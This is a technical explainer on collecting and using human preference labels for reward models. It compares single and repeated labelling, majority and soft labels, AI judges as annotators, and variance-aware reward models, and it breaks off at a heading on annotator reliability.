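With several labels per comparison, a developer can filter by agreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA does this in its public data. Three to five annotators graded each pair from "much better" to "slightly better" in either direction, with no option for a tie. Using the same kind of filter as for HelpSteer3, the team dropped the 10% of comparisons where even the three closest ratings were more than two points apart, because it could not estimate the true preference with confidence. It also dropped the 22% whose average rounded to zero, reasoning that such weak preferences might add noise to training. The weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878.

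These are reasons to expect a benefit, but they don't measure it. The second rule also removes comparisons in which two annotators slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other. If all annotators are equally accurate and all pairs equally hard, a two-to-one majority is right exactly as often as a single label, because the dissenting vote cancels one of the other two. A project that collects one label per comparison would have kept these pairs with no record of the disagreement.

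Direct tests favour training on a mixture of agreement levels. The experiment by Gooding and Mansoor described earlier compared four training sets, including a random sample. The most accurate reward model came from comparisons chosen to match the spread of agreement in the full data, and the least accurate came from those with the lowest agreement.

The reward models also scored news summaries that experts had rated for coherence. The rank correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.54 for the full spread, 0.47 for the random set, 0.35 for the highest agreement and −0.13 for the lowest. When Gooding and Mansoor used the reward models to train a small summariser, the full spread again did best on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries. The random set was similar in make-up to the full spread, so these results are better evidence for leaving the data unfiltered than for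 carefully balancing it.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, found a similar result in a very different setting. They had 50 people judge each pair of video clips of a simulated walking figure and trained a reward model on the majority's choice. A score of 1 means the figure did as well as one trained on the true reward.

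| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The small advantage on running from high agreement is within the random variation between runs. Each label combined up to 50 votes, which mostly averaged out individual mistakes, so the differences must come largely from the pairs themselves.

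### Hard pairs and careless labels

A hard pair can still teach a reward model something, while a careless label cannot. The Bradley-Terry model makes this precise. Suppose that a response's score is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy and length. The information that one label carries about the weight of a feature is then

q(1 − q) × (difference between the two responses in that feature)²

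The first factor is 0.25 for an evenly split pair and only 0.0475 for a 95–5 pair, because a predictable label adds little information. The second factor is zero if the responses are alike. Annotators may split evenly on two near-identical answers, and also on a pair in which one answer is more accurate and the other more concise. The near-identical pair provides almost no information, but the other can provide a great deal about how people trade accuracy against concision. Together, the two factors would explain why the lowest-agreement sets did worst, since they probably contained many near-identical pairs, and why sets of only obvious comparisons were not reliably the best.

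Labels chosen by coin toss carry no information, so adding a batch of them dilutes the rest, but a batch that is less accurate than the rest can still help. For nearly even pairs, adding a small batch improves the estimate if its signal, 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of wrong labels, is more than half that of the existing data. If 18% of the existing labels are wrong, their signal is 0.64, so a new batch helps if its signal exceeds 0.32, meaning fewer than 34% of its labels are wrong.

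OpenAI's weakest labels seem to have met this standard. On the hardest comparisons, the least proficient annotators still agreed with researchers about 65% of the time. If the researchers were wrong on 18% of comparisons, those annotators were wrong on about 27%, so discarding their labels would have done more harm than good. The fifth of HH-RLHF that Wang and colleagues found harmful falls far short of the standard. Models trained on it alone ranked responses worse than chance, so its labels were wrong more often than right, at least as judged by the other labels.

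## Is it better to label more comparisons or to label each one several times?

If labels are the only cost, a developer usually learns more by labelling as many comparisons as possible once each. Repeated labels are worth buying when the comparisons themselves are expensive or the labels are very unreliable, and every project needs some repeated labels to measure agreement. Neither strategy makes up for having too few annotators.

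### What a majority of three buys

Stiennon and colleagues measured the benefit of repeated labels on the subset of their summary comparisons that enough annotators had judged. A single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators did so 77% of the time. Using three annotators therefore raised agreement by five percentage points at three times the labelling cost.

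The model in which annotators err independently predicts a similar gain. Under that model, 72% agreement between two people means that each is right 83.2% of the time. The majority of three is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.925

If the researcher is also right 83.2% of the time, the majority agrees with the researcher in 0.925 × 0.832 + 0.075 × 0.168 = 78% of comparisons.

Annotators could also reach 72% agreement by being unanimous on 44% of comparisons and choosing at random on the other 56%. In that case, taking the majority of three labels would have left agreement with the researchers at 72%, because the majority of three random choices is also random. The observed gain suggests that most of the disputed summaries did have a more popular answer, although we can't tell from it whether the outvoted annotators had made mistakes or had a less common preference. Stiennon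 and colleagues give no margin of error for the gain, and similar figures in their paper have standard errors of 2 to 4 points.

Even if the gain is taken at face value, labelling more comparisons once each is better. For pairs that are close to evenly split, a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² error-free labels, by the formula for random mistakes used earlier. A single label from these annotators is worth 0.44 error-free labels, and a majority of three is worth 0.72. Labelling three comparisons once each is worth 1.32, nearly twice as much as labelling one comparison three times.

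A developer can also improve labels by finding better annotators. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) derive the accuracy of a majority vote among three annotators of different skill. If the annotators are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the majority is right 90.2% of the time, hardly better than the best annotator alone.

### A budget of 12,000 labels

The three-term error formula, with its parts for annotators, comparisons and label error, makes the choice more precise. Suppose a developer can afford 12,000 labels, and that the comparison variance σ_c² and the error variance σ_e² both equal v. Leaving the annotators aside, the two strategies give

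12,000 comparisons labelled once: v/12,000 + v/12,000 = v/6,000

4,000 comparisons labelled three times: v/4,000 + v/12,000 = v/3,000

Repeated labelling doubles the variance. Label error averages out equally well either way, because the number of labels is the same, but 4,000 comparisons are a smaller sample of the questions people might ask and the answers a model might give.

Suppose that 20 annotators share the work equally, and that the rates at which they choose the longer response have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, as in the earlier example. Their tastes contribute an error of 15/√20 = 3.4 points under either strategy. The other two parts together amount to only 0.44 points with single labels and 0.62 with triple labels, so the total error is 3.4 points either way. For a preference estimated from the whole dataset, such as length, the number of labels per comparison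 hardly matters.

The choice matters more for narrow subjects. If only 120 of the labels concern tax law, and all 20 annotators contribute equally to them, the total error is 5.5 points with single labels and 7.0 with triple labels.

Recruiting more people would reduce the largest part of the error, but recruitment has its own price. For Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, a toolkit for simulating human feedback, the price included a test of 25 questions. They started with 34 candidates and kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. That comes to about 53 test answers for each annotator they kept. If each answer cost as much as a label, hiring 100 annotators would use up 5,300 of the 12,000 labels. The error on length would still fall from 3.4 points to 1.6. (This assumes that the test leaves the spread of tastes unchanged, whereas selecting for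 agreement probably narrows it around the researchers' own.)

### When the comparison itself costs money

The calculation changes if preparing a comparison costs something before anyone labels it. Let c be that cost, measured in labels, and let k be the number of labels per comparison. A budget of B labels then pays for B/(c + k) comparisons, and the variance, again leaving the annotators aside, is

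(c + k)(σ_c² + σ_e²/k) / B

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on k. One is kσ_c², which grows with k, and the other is cσ_e²/k, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when

k = √(c × σ_e² / σ_c²)

With equal variances and a preparation cost of four labels, the best number of labels per comparison is √4 = 2. Two labels give 10% less variance than one, three give 7% less, and four are no better than one. When the variances are equal, two labels beat one only if preparing a comparison costs more than two labels. Noisier labels lower that threshold, because a larger σ_e² raises the best k.

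Only work that a second annotator doesn't have to repeat counts towards c. This includes writing the prompt and generating the responses, but not reading them, because every annotator has to do that. For everyday chatbot questions taken from existing logs, c is probably well below 1, which favours single labels. If a specialist spends an hour writing a case that takes ten minutes to judge, c is 6. With equal variances, collecting either two or three labels per case then gives 14% less variance than collecting one, for the same total time.

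### Experiments on training

The formula describes averages, and a learning algorithm may use its data less efficiently. Sheng and colleagues tested this on 12 standard classification datasets. They hid the correct labels, generated new ones that were right with probability p, and trained decision trees on the new labels.

When new examples cost nothing, the better strategy depended on p, the probability that a label is right. On a mushroom dataset, with labels right 60% of the time and 100 examples to start from, relabelling those examples worked better than adding new ones. Adding new examples worked better when labels were right 80% of the time and there were 50 to start from. Sheng and colleagues explain that new examples are most useful while the model is still improving quickly with more data. The 80% experiment is much closer to preference labelling in how often annotators agree, because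 two annotators who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of binary choices, compared with 52% for two who are right 60% of the time.

As the formula predicts, repeated labelling became more attractive as preparation costs rose. When preparing an example cost as much as three labels and labels were right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Higher preparation costs also made repeated labelling more attractive when labels were more accurate. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled errors to a dataset of handwritten digits and found that relabelling old examples became more important relative to adding new ones as the error rate rose.

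*Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) makes the strongest theoretical case for training on single labels. Its method trains a model on the raw labels, then estimates each annotator's error rate from how often that person disagrees with the model. It then retrains the model with more weight on labels from reliable annotators. This works with one label per example as long as each annotator labels enough examples.

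For binary labels, Khetan and colleagues derive an upper limit on the trained model's error. This limit is lowest with one label per example if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time, which corresponds to 71% agreement. They assume that unlabelled examples are free and that the developer assigns annotators at random. Preference data with 70–73% agreement is almost exactly at this threshold, where the limit is about the same for one, two or three labels. At 63% agreement, the figure for HH-RLHF, the limit is about 15% lower with three labels than with one.

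In practice, single labels worked best even with much less accurate annotators. In one test with images in ten categories, 20% of the simulated annotators were always right and the rest guessed, and one label per image gave the best results. One label per photograph was also best when Khetan and colleagues used a budget of 35,000 real crowdworker labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects. However, the advantage of single labels depended partly on the method. In the ten-category test, a standard method that estimates reliability only from annotators' agreement with each other improved as labels per image rose from one to five.

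This method could suppress minority tastes when applied to preferences, as filters based on a reward model's scores can. It also requires a record of who supplied each label, which published datasets often omit.

None of these experiments trained a reward model on human preferences. The closest evidence is a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, which Dorner and Hardt (2024) summarise in *Don't Label Twice*. In that study, with realistic label errors, language models learned more from many examples labelled once than from fewer labelled repeatedly.

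### Choosing between models on a test set

Dorner and Hardt's own result is about evaluating binary classifiers, which include reward models tested on pairwise choices. They proved that with a large enough budget, a test set is most likely to identify the better of two classifiers if each item has one label. They conjecture that the same holds for small budgets, and they found no exception in a numerical search of more than four billion settings.

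In a simplified version of the argument, replacing one label with the majority of three widens the expected gap between the two classifiers' scores by a factor of at most 1.5. Using the three labels on three different items instead makes the measured gap more precise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so the extra items always help more.

Suppose one reward model picks the right response 75% of the time and another 70%, their errors are independent, and labels are right 82% of the time. With 1,500 comparisons labelled once each, the better model has about a 97% chance of scoring higher. With 500 comparisons labelled three times each, the chance is about 92%.

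The theorem has exceptions that matter for preference data, including when comparisons are costly to prepare and when label errors favour the worse model. If hurried annotators tend to pick the longer response and the worse reward model does too, single labels can rank the worse model higher. A majority vote can correct this if each label on the affected comparisons is more likely to be right than wrong.

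Single labels understate models' accuracy even when they rank the models correctly. A reward model that is right 80% of the time would score only 69% on these labels. Dorner and Hardt therefore limit their advice to ranking, and recommend collecting several labels per comparison on a small initial sample to improve the instructions and the choice of annotators.

Projects that need a dependable score for every item require many more labels. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by AI models, uses the Spearman–Brown formula to set the number. If two raters' scores have a correlation of ρ₁, the average of k raters has a reliability of

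ρ_k = kρ₁ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ₁]

where 1 means that another k raters would produce the same scores. In an earlier collection of human-rated drawings, the correlation for creativity was 0.39, which gives a reliability of 0.84 with eight raters. *PainterBench* aims for at least 0.75, and collects 12 ratings per question to allow for uncertainty in its pilot study. For preference labels with a kappa of 0.40, which is close to the correlation when choices are evenly split, three labels give a reliability of 0.67 and five give 0.77. A developer who wants to know how people divide on each individual comparison therefore needs at least five.

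The required number of raters per item can be even higher when the analysis accounts for the same people rating many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), doing so raised the best number for one measure of error from 40 to 100 on DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a dataset of toxic comments. These figures are for testing whether one system is reliably better than another on a measure other than the share of correct answers, so they don't contradict Dorner and Hardt.

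More items cannot remove the error that comes from using a single judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studied benchmarks on which AI models grade other models' answers. With one judge and unlimited items, reliability levelled off at 0.60 on MT-Bench and 0.79 on Arena-Hard. On three of the four benchmarks, two judges with 30 items each were more reliable than one judge with any number of items. On the fourth, AlpacaEval 2, a single judge needed 153 items to match them. The single-judge error is the annotator term in the error formula, in the extreme case where one judge supplies every label. A second judge helps because it adds a second set of preferences, but single-labelled data from many annotators already has that variety.

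### Overlap sets and extra labels where they are needed

A developer can have most comparisons labelled only once and still measure agreement. Stiennon and colleagues did this by giving 10–20% of comparisons to more than one annotator, and they showed annotators some of the disagreements to help them improve. Most batches also included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries, so the team could check whether annotators' standards were drifting. Annotators preferred each source at a roughly constant rate.

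Giving a small overlap set of comparisons a second label reduces precision only slightly. If 1,000 comparisons get a second label, 12,000 labels cover 11,000 comparisons instead of 12,000. This raises the variance of the estimate by about 8% if the variance between comparisons equals the variance between annotators on the same comparison. At 70% agreement, the overlap set measures the agreement rate to within 2.8 percentage points at 95% confidence.

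Some of the repeats should go back to the same annotator. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues needed both repeat answers and a "no preference" button to tell reliably whether to average out disagreement, personalise the model or ask for more information.

Developers can also save money by buying extra labels only where they might change the result. Dorner and Hardt mention the simplest version, which is to collect two labels and buy a third only if they differ. The result is the same as a majority of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. At 70% agreement, this method needs an average of 2.3 labels per comparison instead of 3.

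A version that needs even fewer labels per comparison starts with one and adds more only if an existing reward model scores the other response higher. The table compares these designs for a budget of 12,000 labels, assuming 70% agreement, independent errors and, for the last row, a reward model that is right 75% of the time. The final column is the number of comparisons multiplied by (1 − 2e)².

| Design | Comparisons | Wrong labels | Equivalent error-free comparisons |
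|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 12,000 | 18% | 4,800 |
| Majority of three | 4,000 | 9% | 2,700 |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | 5,200 | 9% | 3,500 |
| One label, with more if the reward model disagrees | 8,000 | 10% | 5,200 |

The last design looks best overall, but its errors are more common where the reward model was already wrong. The share of wrong labels falls from 18% to 6% where the model was right, but rises to 21% where it was wrong. This happens because annotators' mistakes that match the model's are not rechecked, while correct labels that contradict the model are rechecked and occasionally overturned. The new labels therefore tend to confirm the existing model's mistakes. Rechecking comparisons with a small reward margin, whichever response the annotator picked, avoids this problem.

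Sheng and colleagues tested selection of this kind on their 12 datasets. Each example started with three labels, each with a 60% chance of being right, and they then used each method to add labels two at a time. Average accuracy was 73.7% when the extra labels were spread evenly, 76.4% when they went to examples with uncertain votes, and 78.8% when they went to examples for which a set of models gave uncertain predictions. Combining both kinds of uncertainty gave 79.5%.

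A simpler rule, which sent extra labels to whichever examples had the most evenly split votes, failed because a few examples used up most of the team's labelling budget. If annotators are right 60% of the time, a vote of 600 to 400 still looks divided, even though the correct answer is virtually certain. The problem would be worse with preference data, because when people disagree over a matter of taste, the vote stays divided however many of them are asked.

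*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a method that stops collecting labels for an image once the estimated confidence in the answer is high enough. In simulations with 15,000 labels, the method labelled roughly 50% more images with accurate annotators and 23% more with less accurate ones. These gains are over methods that use several labels per image, so they don't show that the method beats labelling every image once.

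Extra labels may also fail to settle the comparisons on which annotators disagree most. Dsouza and Kovatchev added labels to the 13% of their comparisons on which two students had disagreed most. Krippendorff's alpha on these rose from −0.69 to −0.11, which still means no agreement, and they conclude that adding labels has much the same effect as discarding the comparisons. However, the additional labels came from the same two students' separate ratings of each response, and new annotators might have produced a clearer majority.

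Limiting each annotator's workload addresses a different part of the error and needs no extra labels. If nobody supplies more than a share s of the data, the effective number of annotators is at least 1/s, so a cap of 1% guarantees at least 100. The cap should also apply within important topics, which random assignment helps to ensure. Mixing annotators across batches is also better than giving each batch its own team. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* found that separate teams add differences between batches, so an evaluation needs a larger budget to overcome them.

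### An AI judge as the second annotator

A language model can add a second label to every comparison for much less than a person would cost. Dubois and colleagues built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from several models and prompts. The pool's labels matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. The pool cost $12 per 1,000 comparisons, and human labels cost $300. At those prices, using the pool to label 12,000 comparisons twice, once with the responses in each order, costs as much as 960 human labels.

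Labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt are good enough to train on. A policy trained on them beat a reference model in 50% of human judgements, compared with 55% for a policy trained on human labels and 44% for the model before preference training.

But one judge that labels every comparison would supply half of all labels. If 20 people share the other half equally, the effective number of annotators falls from 20 to 3.8, so the judge's preferences would strongly influence the reward.

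Jha measured one such taste with three open-weight judges, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google. On comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict with the responses in either order, all three agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers more often than with its experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. On all comparisons the gap was smaller, at 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two judges it was not clearly different from zero. A developer who adds such a judge to expert labels may still shift them towards the crowdworkers' choices. Jha suggests as an explanation that the judges may have learned from crowdworkers' preferences during their own training, but could not test this.

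How a developer asks the question affected the verdicts more than the choice of human group did. Swapping the order of the responses reversed the judges' preferences on 24% to 45% of comparisons. When Jha changed only the output format, from a structured record to a single number, one judge gave the same answer on just 47% of 500 comparisons. Of the reversals, 146 went from the first response to the second and 3 went the other way. Developers should therefore always run a judge in both orders and check its output format on a sample that people have labelled.

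Adding more judges helps less if they share biases. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than people did, and took this as a possible sign of bias and a lack of diversity. Jha's three judges leaned in the same direction despite coming from two companies. *Ask Which, Not How Good* found large benefits from a second judge, which shows that judges also differ. However, its reliability figures measure consistency across judges, so a bias they all share would count as reliability.

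It is safer to use an AI judge to choose which comparisons get a second human label than to count its choice as a vote. If the judge's choice differs from the annotator's regardless of which answer is shown first, another person can label the comparison. A second person should also label a random sample of the comparisons where the judge and the annotator agree, because both may have made the same mistake, such as preferring the longer answer.

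## How should several labels on one comparison be used in training?

Suppose three of four annotators prefer response A and one prefers B. A developer can train on the winner alone, on the 3–1 split, or on a label that accounts for estimates of which annotators are reliable. Training on the split usually makes a reward model's probabilities match people's votes more closely. It has a smaller and less consistent effect on how often the model picks the better response.

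### Majority label or soft label

The majority label records only that A won, so the reward model trains on a 3–1 vote exactly as it would on a 4–0 vote. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose A, here 0.75. If Δ is the reward margin of A over B, the losses are

majority label: −log σ(Δ)

soft label: −0.75 log σ(Δ) − 0.25 log σ(−Δ)

Like the loss on a single label, the majority loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The soft loss is lowest when the model gives A a 75% chance of winning, at a margin of log 3, or about 1.10.

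| Reward margin | Predicted chance of A | Loss, majority label | Loss, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.26 |

A soft label limits the margin only where annotators split, because a 4–0 vote gives a soft label of 1. Four votes are also a small sample. A 3–1 vote is consistent with anywhere from 19% to 99% of the population preferring A, so the model has to learn the true share from many similar comparisons.

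Even a perfect soft label doesn't ensure that the policy's answers reflect the split between annotators. If the original model writes A and B equally often and the drift penalty β is 1, the best policy writes A 75% of the time, which matches the split. At the β of 0.05 that OpenAI used for summaries, the odds in favour of A become 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one, so the best policy almost never writes B, even though the reward still reflects the disagreement.

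### One random vote per comparison

Suppose the developer draws one of the four votes at random and ignores the other three. The loss is −log σ(Δ) with probability 0.75 and −log σ(−Δ) with probability 0.25, so its average equals the soft-label loss. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves this for any number of options. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, with unlimited data, any labelling scale gives a reward model the same loss, provided the labels average to the share of the population that prefers A.

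Single labels from randomly chosen people can therefore preserve information that majority voting discards. Take 1,000 similar comparisons in which 75% of the population prefers A:

- With one random annotator each, about 750 labels favour A, and the best margin is 1.10.
- With the majority of three, about 844 favour A, and the margin rises to 1.69.
- With the majority of nine, about 951 favour A, and the margin rises to 2.97.

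The more votes the developer buys for each comparison, the more the majority labels overstate how much people agree. Majority voting helps if the dissenting votes are mistakes, because it removes them, but if they reflect lasting tastes, it discards the preferences of a quarter of the population.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses this trade-off for a simple classifier. When the assumed formula for annotators' choices is correct, training on every label recovers the right probabilities, while training on majority votes makes the classifier overconfident by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of annotators. Quadrupling the annotators per item also cuts the variance of the classifier's direction, which determines its choices, to about a quarter when training on every label but only to about half when training on majority votes.

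The advantage reverses when the formula is wrong, for example because the model ignores differences in annotators' reliability. Extra labels then stop reducing the variance if the developer trains on all of them, but still reduce it, at the same slower rate as before, if the developer trains on majority votes. The theory assumes that all annotators apply the same underlying standard, so it covers differences in error but not in taste.

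Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the options on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with many people's votes on what each one shows. They measured how well a network predicted the spread of votes, using a loss where lower is better. The loss was 0.510 with soft labels, 0.505 with random votes redrawn on each pass through the data, and 0.728 with majority labels. Accuracy differed much less, at 86.9%, 87.0% and 85.7% respectively.

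When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each drawn label for 50 passes instead of redrawing it, the loss rose to 0.669, presumably because the network memorised individual votes. The labels in single-labelled preference data never change, so training on them is equivalent to training on soft labels only while the model doesn't memorise them. Training for a single pass, as OpenAI did with its summary data, reduces the risk of memorisation.

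The benefit of soft labels can also be small. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), a study of subjective tasks with few annotations per item, found that soft labels gave only slightly better calibration than hard labels.

A single annotator can also supply a soft label. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response, which would give one such answer the same training target as a 3–1 vote. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer scales were more accurate than those trained on binary labels. The method depends on annotators estimating other people's preferences without bias, which is a different task from reporting their own.

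### Margins and weights

A developer can also keep one winner per comparison and use the vote to adjust the loss. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, subtract a margin term m from the reward margin:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m), where m = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

With n = 4 votes, a 3–1 split gives m = 0.5, a unanimous vote gives 1, and a tie gives 0. The winning response has to score m points further ahead to reach the same loss, so the model learns to separate the two responses more widely when annotators agree than when they are divided.

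Unlike a soft label, this method, which the paper calls regularisation, doesn't limit the margin. If 75% of the labels on many similar pairs favour A and m is 0.5 for all of them, the best margin is 1.40 instead of 1.10. The margin therefore overstates agreement on these pairs, though it is still smaller than the margin on unanimous pairs.

Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model, Llama-3 70B, judge each training pair ten times because collecting new votes was too expensive. They tested the resulting reward model on 150 comparisons, for which three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The reward model's correlation with these estimates hardly changed on the 100 comparisons from datasets used in training (0.734 to 0.749), but it rose from 0.377 to 0.488 on the 50 from other datasets. The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several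 correct answers and stayed at about 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer.

With only 50 comparisons, the larger gain could be due to chance. Also, ten answers from one language model reflect that model's uncertainty, which may not match how people's labels would split.

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared two ways to use the strength of the annotators' combined preference, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Subtracting the strength inside the loss, as in the margin method, scored 91.5% on RewardBench, the same as ignoring it. Multiplying the whole loss by the strength scored 92.7%. Multiplying has the effect of making stronger preferences appear more often in the data, without requiring any particular gap between scores. It also scored highest when training started from a model already trained to predict helpfulness (93.7%, against 93.0% and 92.7% for the other two), though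 these are small differences on one benchmark.

### Do reward models recognise disputed comparisons?

Ideally, a reward model would give a small margin when annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* tested this with models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using MultiPref or HelpSteer2 as training data. The paper trained some models on one combined label per comparison and others on every annotator's label separately, then tested them on 500 new comparisons from each dataset.

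They found that even after training on all the labels, the models scored the two responses nearly as far apart on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. One model was trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most called a tie. Strong disagreement therefore reduced the gap less than disagreement in general.

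Training on all labels made the Bradley-Terry models less confident in general. On MultiPref, the average probability they gave to their preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. This drop in confidence did not help identify the disputed pairs.

The study measures that ability with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen strongly disputed pair has a smaller reward margin than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.458 on MultiPref with combined labels and 0.438 with all labels. On HelpSteer2 they scored 0.482 and 0.489, respectively. Nemotron, a public reward model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.400 on MultiPref.

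Scores below 0.5 are possible because a small margin can also mean that nobody sees much difference between the responses. If the comparison group included such ties, the models would often have ranked them as more disputed than the real disputes. A single score per response cannot distinguish indifference from a population split into two camps. AI judges have a similar problem. On MultiPref, a language model named a winner about as often in disputed comparisons (73.8%) as in agreed ones (73.1%).

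### Predicting a spread as well as a score

*Diverging Preferences* proposes an alternative that predicts a mean reward and a variance for each response. It treats A's reward minus B's as normally distributed and divides that distribution into ranges, one for each answer annotators can give. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference for A, and anything above 1.5 is a significant preference for A. The cut-offs for B are the same but negative. Training fits the predicted share of each answer to the annotators' answers.

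The variance lets the model distinguish two situations that a soft label of 0.75 treats alike. In both, A's reward is higher 75% of the time:

| Mean difference | Standard deviation | A significantly | A slightly | Tie | B slightly | B significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.5 | 1% | 36% | 58% | 5% | 0% |
| 2.70 | 4 | 62% | 9% | 8% | 6% | 15% |

People hardly care in the first row, while in the second many have strong and opposing preferences.

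This model scored an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref, 0.16 higher than the Bradley-Terry model with combined labels. Its accuracy at predicting individual annotators' choices was almost the same (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2 its AUROC was 0.582. A version that predicts how many people would give each rating from 1 to 5 scored 0.648 there, but was about two points less accurate. An earlier mean-and-variance method, which learns only from which response won, was far less accurate (53.3% on MultiPref).

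Only 11% of MultiPref's comparisons are strongly disputed, so an AUROC of 0.615 is still too low for reliable filtering. If the model's scores follow roughly normal distributions and a developer flags the 10% of comparisons with the highest predicted divisiveness, about one in five of those flagged would be strongly disputed.

### Why choices alone cannot fix the mean and variance

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain why models that learn only from choices struggle to estimate a variance. If response A's reward has mean r_A and standard deviation s_A, and likewise for B, then

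P(A ≻ B) = Φ[(r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 75% share requires the fraction inside the brackets to equal 0.674. A mean difference of 0.95 with both standard deviations at 1 satisfies this, and so does a difference of 9.5 with both at 10. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number, or adding a constant to every mean, never changes a predicted choice.

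That proof does not rule out learning which of two responses has the larger variance, because rescaling preserves the ratio of the two variances. The practical difficulty is greater, because each comparison has four unknowns but only one observed share.

Fang and colleagues add two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. Each response gets a label for whether it passes each threshold, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. If a response passes the thresholds with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding normal quantiles, then

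s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and one response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 31% of the time. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −0.5, which gives the response a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 1.33. Another response, with probabilities of 93% and 7% for the same thresholds, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.67. The first response has the higher mean, but the second is safer because its standard deviation is lower.

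The team trained reward models on four datasets with several labels per comparison. The table gives the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter models on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

| Training data and test | Soft labels | Majority labels | Mean and variance, no anchors | With anchors (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
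| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| PersonalLLM, PPE-P | 59.2% | 59.5% | 59.5% | 60.8% |

On HelpSteer2, the fourth dataset, anchors also gave the best-calibrated predictions. Without anchors, adding a variance made little difference to accuracy, as the theory suggests. Soft labels did not consistently beat majority labels on accuracy, but they made PPO training more stable. Policies trained with the majority-label model or the model without anchors deteriorated quickly as they exploited errors in the reward, while those trained with anchors stayed stable.

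Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from the annotators, so part of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model. This would fit the large gains on RewardBench and the small or no gains on human preferences. Using these labels also means that the estimated variance may reflect how hard the judge's score is to predict rather than how much people disagree. Asking annotators to rate each response as bad, normal or good would address both problems.

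*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses the same three quality labels in a model that predicts a distribution over ratings. Unlike a normal distribution, the predicted distribution can have two peaks, one for people who like a response and one for people who dislike it. Adding the quality labels changed the model's average benchmark score by between −0.3 and +0.7 points, a much smaller change than anchors made to the RewardBench results above.

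Another option is to train several reward models. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) look for a set of models whose preferences split in the same proportions as the annotators'. For the 3–1 vote, three of four equally weighted models should prefer A. The developer trains a separate policy on each reward model and can pick one at random for each request, so about a quarter of requests go to the policy trained on the minority's preference.

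Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models can approximately match how annotators split, and their trained sets came closer than any single reward model could. But the models in a set need not correspond to real groups of people. If two comparisons each split annotators evenly, annotator identities are needed to tell whether the same people were on the same side both times, because the vote shares are the same either way.

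### Estimating each annotator's reliability

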